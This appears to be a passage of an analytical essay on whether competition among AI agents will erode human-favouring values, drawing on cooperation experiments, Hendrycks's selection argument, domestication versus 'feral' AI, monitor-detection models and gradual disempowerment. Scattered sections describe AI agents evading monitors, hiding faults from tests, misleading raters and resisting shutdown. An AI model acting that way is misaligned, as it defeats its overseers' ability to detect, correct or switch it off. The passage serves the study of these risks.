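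*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on this question. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give resources to a recipient, who received twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

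Claude and GPT-4o never competed, because all the agents in a run used the same model, so the differences between models described earlier don't show that Claude's values would beat GPT-4o's. The results within each run are more relevant. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out. This happened in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Generosity may therefore help an agent in a population that punishes meanness and hurt it in one that doesn't.

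The first generation's generosity also seemed to matter. In the three Claude runs that developed cooperation, the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent of its resources. In the two that failed, it gave 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups starting below some threshold end up not cooperating. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but if one exists, small differences between founding groups could have lasting effects. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so some of the increase in generosity probably came from how agents wrote new strategies, not from which agents survived.

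*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* allows a more direct comparison of values at equal capability. Its 512 simulated users each chose a small model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI as their assistant and told it to be either "Collective", looking after the group, or "Selfish". Each model wrote hundreds of strategies of each kind, so the Collective and Selfish assistants came from the same models. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 percent for the worst total result a group could get and 100 percent for the best.

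| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, the Selfish version of every model was more common than the Collective version of the same model in all three games. Because the two versions have the same underlying capability, this difference is an effect of values, or at least of instructions that work like values. In groups of four, the result depended on the game. The Collective version of every model did better when assistants harvested a shared resource.

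The public goods game shows why group size matters. A player who contributes gives up 1 unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among the whole group. The contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. If half of all users choose Collective, about one in sixteen random groups of four will have no Selfish members, but practically no groups of 64 will. Groups without Selfish members do very well, and other users copy them.

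Some of the disadvantage came from wasted contributions rather than from generosity itself. In the disaster game, the group does best when exactly half of the players contribute, and groups with many Collective assistants contributed too much. A cleverer assistant with the same concern for the group would have wasted less. The simulation also leaves out the effort or expense of switching, brand loyalty and any other reason for choosing an assistant besides its results. The players were anonymous, so nobody could refuse to deal with a selfish assistant.

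In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) put eight agents into a simulated society of hunter-gatherers. All of them ran on GPT-5-mini and aimed to survive and reproduce, but they were split evenly among four moral types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared about others in return, family-focused agents about their relatives, and selfish agents only about themselves. All the agents could hunt together, share food, talk, rob and fight. Children inherited their parents' type.

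The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Family-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

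Overall, universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish ones in 4, although they all had the same underlying model and ultimate aim. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of judging others. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents helped everybody, so they didn't need to judge anyone, and others quickly recognised them as helpful. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked each other because they expected no help from their own kind.

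There were only four hidden-type runs, and a type that normally survives half the time, as universal agents did when types were visible, would survive all four about 6 percent of the time by chance. The low survival of selfish agents is also partly a result of how Zhou and colleagues defined selfishness. Newborns start out weak and usually need food from a parent, but selfish agents were defined as having children without looking after them, even though feeding their young would have improved their chances of leaving descendants.

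The effect of a value can also depend on capability. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of AI agents that started out either altruistic or selfish fished from a shared lake. Altruistic groups did better with larger models, but selfish groups often survived longer with smaller ones, because the altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. Altruism helped only agents that were good enough at judging how much they could safely catch. The experiment compared whole groups, so it doesn't show whether a selfish agent would beat an altruistic one in the same group.

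People who test AI models can also reward values, but only the values they see. In Eicher's simulation, models that test well have more successors. One version drew beliefs from three clusters: good ones that tested well, harmful ones that tested equally well, and roughly neutral ones that tested poorly. When the harmful cluster supplied a tenth of the beliefs at the start, 32 percent of the final beliefs were deceptive, meaning harmful but good-looking on the test. Part of that increase arises because some beliefs in the other clusters also met this definition from the start.

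Eicher then tried several remedies. On its own, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average real worth of the surviving beliefs by 0.06. Gradually improving the evaluators' judgement cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered models' test scores. Combining both changes with random mutation, which introduced new beliefs for selection to act on, worked best. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points and average real worth rose by 0.12, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher didn't try the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three were necessary.

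## What independence would mean for arguments about gradual erosion

According to gradual-erosion arguments, competition among AI agents will, over many generations, remove the values that favour humans, even if nobody wants this. If capability and values are independent, some of the evidence for these arguments is weaker. But the best-known version rests on the assumption that selfish agents win because they are selfish, which could still be true.

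### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues from five premises:

1. AI agents will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, customise or imitate what already exists.
3. Some traits will make agents spread faster.
4. Selfish traits will be among them.
5. Generations will be short, so selection will have time to change the population.

He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it to. This definition is broad enough that it often includes an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job.

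Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Hendrycks imagines companies that give agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with constraints. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a few things more, so it will generally do better, even if it seldom breaks the law. Similarly, an agent that a company relies on for its daily work is hard to switch off, so it will tend to outlast one that is easy to replace.

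These are examples of direct selection. Even if the two marketing agents were equally good at planning, the law-abiding one would be at a disadvantage. Anyone who rejects the fourth premise therefore has to argue that such constraints don't reduce fitness, for instance because fines and lost customers cancel out whatever law-breaking earns. Extra options can even be a handicap when other people know about them. For example, a client may let an agent handle money only if they are sure it won't steal.

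Independence weakens some of Hendrycks's historical evidence for his claim that competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning systems have since replaced such programs because they perform better, although even their makers don't fully understand them. This looks like indirect selection. Transparency itself didn't drive customers away, but it was rare among the most capable systems, so it declined as they replaced weaker ones. Honesty would decline in the same way only if it were also rarer among capable systems, and tests of existing models don't show a consistent pattern of that kind.

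*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants can disempower their users, describes how indirect selection might occur in the near future. Teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people who work alone because the teams are more efficient, even if their work expresses systematically different values. Those values would then spread because they came with efficiency. If developers could make equally efficient assistants with other values, customers could have the efficiency without the change in values.

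Bostrom made an earlier erosion argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which is about the descendants of humans, including minds that run on computers. He worried that agents who devote some of their time and resources to things like art, play and love could lose out to agents who devote all of theirs to spreading, until nothing we care about is left. He thought that in some conditions only global coordination could prevent this, by changing which traits help agents spread.

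Bostrom's argument is compatible with his later orthogonality thesis, because it is also about direct selection. An agent that loves music could be as intelligent as any other and still fall behind because it spends hours on music. Bostrom's argument differs from Hendrycks's because a patient agent can postpone its music, as in the strategy-stealing argument, but can't postpone a refusal to break the law. Bostrom's worry therefore depends more than Hendrycks's does on agents being impatient, or on competition never ending.

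### Breeders and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. They argue that the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. In their view, Hendrycks draws conclusions that require blind selection after showing only that AI meets the three conditions.

Godfrey-Smith treats evolution as more or less Darwinian. AI development is an atypical case, partly because engineers often make large redesigns instead of small changes. The most important factor is who controls reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models are thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

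If developers and customers reject selfish models, values that favour humans have an advantage in b_v, the effect of a value on fitness at equal capability. That would be better for people than neutrality, but the advantage lasts only as long as someone keeps rejecting selfish models.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how much rejection it takes. In the model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share x of their resources to humans. Misaligned variants leave nothing, but monitors detect each one with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if and only if

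σq < x

Monitors here include developers who retire misbehaving models and customers who leave. Suppose aligned agents leave 10 percent of their resources to people, and monitors catch half of all misaligned agents and take 30 percent of what they have. The expected penalty is 15 percent, so aligned agents spread. If monitors catch only a quarter, the penalty falls to 7.5 percent and misaligned agents spread. The value is neutral only if the expected penalty is exactly 10 percent.

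The result also depends on who does the monitoring. If AI agents from the same population act as monitors, and only the aligned ones report anything, detection becomes less likely as misaligned agents spread. In the example with the 15 percent penalty, misaligned agents die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above that share. A population could therefore look stable for a long time and then change quickly after one large developer made a mistake.

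Heylighen agrees with Boudry and Friederich that the way people select AI would not give it a desire for power. People select AI that satisfies its users, which he thinks makes it submissive and prone to flattery. He worries that it will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and push them towards extremes. If he is right, people's own choices could remove a value that favours humans, because a model that tells users unwelcome truths may be better for them and still lose them to a model that doesn't.

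Boudry and Friederich also consider a selfish AI that hides its motives from the people selecting it. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the scenario can't explain how selfishness evolves. But faults can become hidden without any intention to hide them. Suppose half of the models with some fault show it in tests and the other half don't. If developers discard every model that shows the fault, the only faulty models left will be those that pass the tests.

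Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, they would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. After many generations, such systems might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That might prevent selfishness from evolving, but humans would have no particular reason to expect the plan to favour them.

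*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry, 2026) defends the comparison with domestication against Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who had objected that nobody controls the copying of openly available models because hobbyists, online platforms and criminals all do some of the selecting. Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of uncoordinated people produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs, and their different aims made it less likely that all breeds would end up alike. This is a good reply to the claim that selection is already blind. It matters less to someone who simply wants human-favouring values to last, since many careless breeders could remove them too.

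Another of their objections is that farmers select animals for traits like the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry points out that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades without making them harder to control. In effect, he argues that capability and the desire to dominate are independent. Chess programs are weak evidence for this, because a program that can only choose chess moves has no opportunity to resist control.

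The objection also partly holds if capability and values are independent. Suppose one agent in a hundred, at every level of capability, would resist being switched off. Capability and resistance are then independent, but a highly capable agent that resists is much harder to stop than a weak one. Selection for capability can therefore make a value more dangerous without making it more common.

In a published reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even selection fully controlled by humans could go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way. But a developer who overlooks a rare fault in a model may release millions of copies at once, while a breeder who misses one in a puppy has only one bad dog.

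Boudry also writes that a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. That seems too strong. Developers use test results and user ratings to decide which models to keep and build on, and a model can sometimes improve both by misleading people.

The two sides agree more about what to do. Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a contest like the long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs hunting down the feral ones. That outcome depends on the domesticated AIs keeping their values while competing with opponents that aren't limited by them.

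### Erosion by selection and by drift

Suppose that 90 percent of AI agents have a value that favours humans. The table compares what happens if the value reduces fitness by 1 percent per generation, if it is neutral, and if it is neutral but one in every hundred successors fails to inherit it.

| Generation | Costs 1% of fitness | Neutral (expected share) | Neutral, 1% of successors lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
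| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 77% | 90% | 33% |
| 200 | 55% | 90% | 12% |
| 500 | 6% | 90% | 0.6% |

Selection works slowly at first because few agents lack the value. In the first generation, it reduces the share of agents with the value by only about 0.09 percentage points, while faulty inheritance reduces it by 0.9 points. Showing that the value has no effect on competition would rule out erosion by selection, which is initially the slower of the two.

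The table's figures for selection don't account for luck, and the expected share in the neutral case doesn't show its effect. A neutral value's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share, so this one, which starts at 90 percent, has a 10 percent chance of dying out.

Real values probably affect fitness at least a little, so both selection and luck will influence them. Motoo Kimura worked out an approximate formula for this situation. In a population with N equal lineages, a value that starts with share p and reduces fitness by a small fraction s takes over with probability

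(e^(2Nsp) − 1)/(e^(2Ns) − 1)

If Ns is very small, this is close to p, as it would be for a neutral value. The next table applies the formula to a value that starts at 90 percent and reduces fitness by 1 percent.

| Effective number of lineages | Chance that the value dies out | The same chance if it were neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 10% |
| 100 | 21% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 10% |

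With twenty lineages, random drift would either eliminate the value or spread it to every lineage in about thirteen generations on average. In that time, selection alone would reduce the value's share only from 90 to 89 percent. With thousands of lineages, drift takes so long that selection determines the outcome first. As a rough rule, drift outweighs selection when the disadvantage s is well below 1/N, where N is the number of lineages, so neutrality is a matter of degree. Among twenty lineages, a 1 percent disadvantage is almost neutral, but a 10 percent disadvantage would raise the chance of loss to about a third.

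Going feral could therefore make erosion more likely in two ways. It could make human-favouring values a greater disadvantage, because nobody would be rejecting selfish agents. It could also greatly increase N, because copies of a model that changed and competed independently could each start a lineage. A disadvantage too small to matter among twenty developers might matter a great deal among a million independent agents.

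The speed of any erosion also depends on how long a generation lasts. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) estimate that a cycle of training and deployment now takes between three months and a year. At that rate, two hundred generations would take 50 to 200 years, which leaves people plenty of time to notice a decline and respond. Hendrycks expects generations to become much shorter, perhaps with several passing within minutes, so that millions or billions could pass within a human lifetime.

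Some people hope that AIs will spare humanity even if they care about it only very slightly, because such slight concern would hardly affect their ability to compete. If agents spend a millionth of their resources on humans and their fitness falls by the same fraction, selection alone would take about 2.2 million generations to reduce them from 90 to 50 percent of the population. That is around 550,000 years if a new generation appears every three months, but only about four years if one appears every minute. A millionth of the agents' resources might also be too little to protect people if the competition damaged the planet.

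### Consequences for developers

If human-favouring values have nearly no effect on how well an agent competes, the values that developers choose now could last a long time, because competition won't steadily push against them. Developers then don't have to give up a scruple just because they expect the market to remove it later.

Neutral faults would also last. Markets are good at removing faults that annoy customers, but a neutral fault doesn't annoy them enough to change which models they choose. If a tenth of all models have such a fault, it has a one in ten chance of spreading to all of them. Developers can't rely on competition to expose it, so they have to look for it themselves.

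Neutrality also makes it important that several developers choose values independently. If one developer supplied the whole market and had a 90 percent chance of getting a value right, there would be a 10 percent chance that no AI had it. With ten independent developers, each with the same 90 percent chance, that risk would fall to one in ten billion.

Hendrycks describes an optimistic scenario in which a single laboratory with trustworthy researchers dominates the market, so nearly all advanced AI reflects their good intentions. He considers this highly improbable. In a market with few lineages, one laboratory could dominate partly by luck, but it could just as easily be one with careless researchers.

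Having more competing lineages helps preserve a value only if the value's effect on fitness is close to zero or positive. Going from twenty lineages to a thousand makes the value less likely to disappear by chance, but it also makes selection against a disadvantageous value more effective. In the table above, it raises the chance of losing the value from 12 to 86 percent. Developers who want the benefits of diversity therefore also have to keep the value's disadvantage small, for example by finding honest sales methods that work as well as dishonest ones.

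To prevent erosion through faulty inheritance, developers have to restore lost values. If 1 percent of the successors of models with a value lose it in each generation, the share of models with the value stays at 90 percent only if developers restore it in 9 percent of the successors of models without it. If they restore it in only 1 percent, the share falls towards half. Developers can restore a value only if they notice its loss, and the loss of a neutral value would not show up in sales or capability scores.

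### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a different erosion argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people. If AI takes over the work, the systems may stop serving human interests, even if no AI tries to seize power.

Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas produce it mostly out of self-interest, and customers can buy it because they earn money from their own work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 percent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, much less money would reach ordinary people unless governments redistributed it, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

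States also depend on their citizens, who pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI with one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its people. Suppose a state gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on AI companies. A strike by half of all workers would cost it 40 percent of its revenue. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it 10 percent. The workers would have lost most of their bargaining power without any change in what AI agents value.

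Kulveit and colleagues say that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did what its instructions specified. Independence would not weaken this part of the argument at all, and neither would fitness-neutrality.

Mohseni's model supports the point about bargaining. Suppose an AI that cares nothing for humans could produce 95 percent as much without them as with them. It would give up at most 5 percent of all resources for their cooperation. If people need 8 percent to be as well off as they were before AI, the AI would not accept any agreement that gives them enough. Economic growth could reduce the share they need, but as AI becomes fully independent of people, the most it would give up for their help falls to zero.

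Other parts of *Gradual Disempowerment* do rely on selection, though mostly among companies, states and ideas rather than AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that give AI more control. Countries that keep humans in charge of defence or economic planning could similarly fall behind their rivals. People who resist the pressure to replace humans would eventually lose their positions to people who don't.

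Independence between an AI's capability and its values doesn't answer the prediction that competition will gradually erode human oversight. Oversight takes time, so it could put a company at a disadvantage even if every available AI had excellent values. Those who doubt the prediction would have to show that oversight pays for itself, perhaps by preventing expensive mistakes, or that regulators can impose the same delay on every company.

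Cultural evolution is the closest parallel to selection among AI values. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and practices as variants that compete to spread. In the past, an ideology that destroyed the people who held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could also preserve and spread ideas, an ideology could do people much more harm without disappearing.

An early example of a behaviour pattern spreading between AI models began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass between lineages without helping any of the models to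 compete.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) reads Kulveit and colleagues' argument as relying on competitive selection among many systems. It argues that a single AI with no harmful final goal could also leave humans with authority in name only, because managing their power to overrule it would be its best strategy. But the strike example involves no competition between AIs, so this reading leaves out much of Kulveit and colleagues' case. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted. A long interruption would give people more time, but it wouldn't restore their bargaining power in work that AI had already taken over.

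AI values could still make disempowerment less harmful. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, which limits what a government can do. AI soldiers that refused to fire on peaceful protesters would preserve some of that limit. But governments may want AI partly because it doesn't challenge authority, and a government that chooses its soldiers' values is unlikely to choose disobedience. A willingness to refuse orders could be a serious disadvantage in competing for military contracts, even if it made no difference in the wider market.

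### How reassuring independence would be

If capability and values are independent and human-favouring values have little effect on fitness, erosion isn't inevitable, and developers can build better models without expecting each generation to be a little worse for people. Even if these values carry a small disadvantage, it may hardly matter while there are few lineages, and developers can restore lost values. At today's pace, a steady 1 percent disadvantage would take decades to do much damage.

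The opposing case is that neutrality leaves the outcome to luck and a few developers, who may choose badly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that competitive pressures could favour the least conscientious people and organisations. Selection among developers could then erode a value even if it had no effect on how finished models compete.

Neutrality may also be temporary, because a value's effect on fitness depends on the circumstances. In the model by Lo and Zhao, helping humans uses resources that an AI lineage could have used to make copies. Helping can still benefit the lineage if a shared failure occasionally disables all of it and people prefer to restore the copies that helped them. Selection then favours lineages that help some of the time, as a form of insurance.

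Suppose such a failure happens in 2 percent of generations, helping reduces an agent's normal growth by 10 percent, and people always restore the helpful copies and never the others. Selection then favours a lineage whose copies help humans 20 percent of the time. If the lineage can also restore itself, but only a tenth as well as people can, the figure drops to about 10 percent. Once it can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours no help at all. If people restore helpful and unhelpful copies equally often, selection never favours helping, however much the AI depends on humans, because lineages that don't help get the same benefits.

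Lo and Zhao also find that values established through human control can erode after that control ends, unless people keep rewarding helpful behaviour. A value might therefore seem neutral or even advantageous in every test developers run while they control which models spread, but become a disadvantage once AI systems can maintain and copy themselves.
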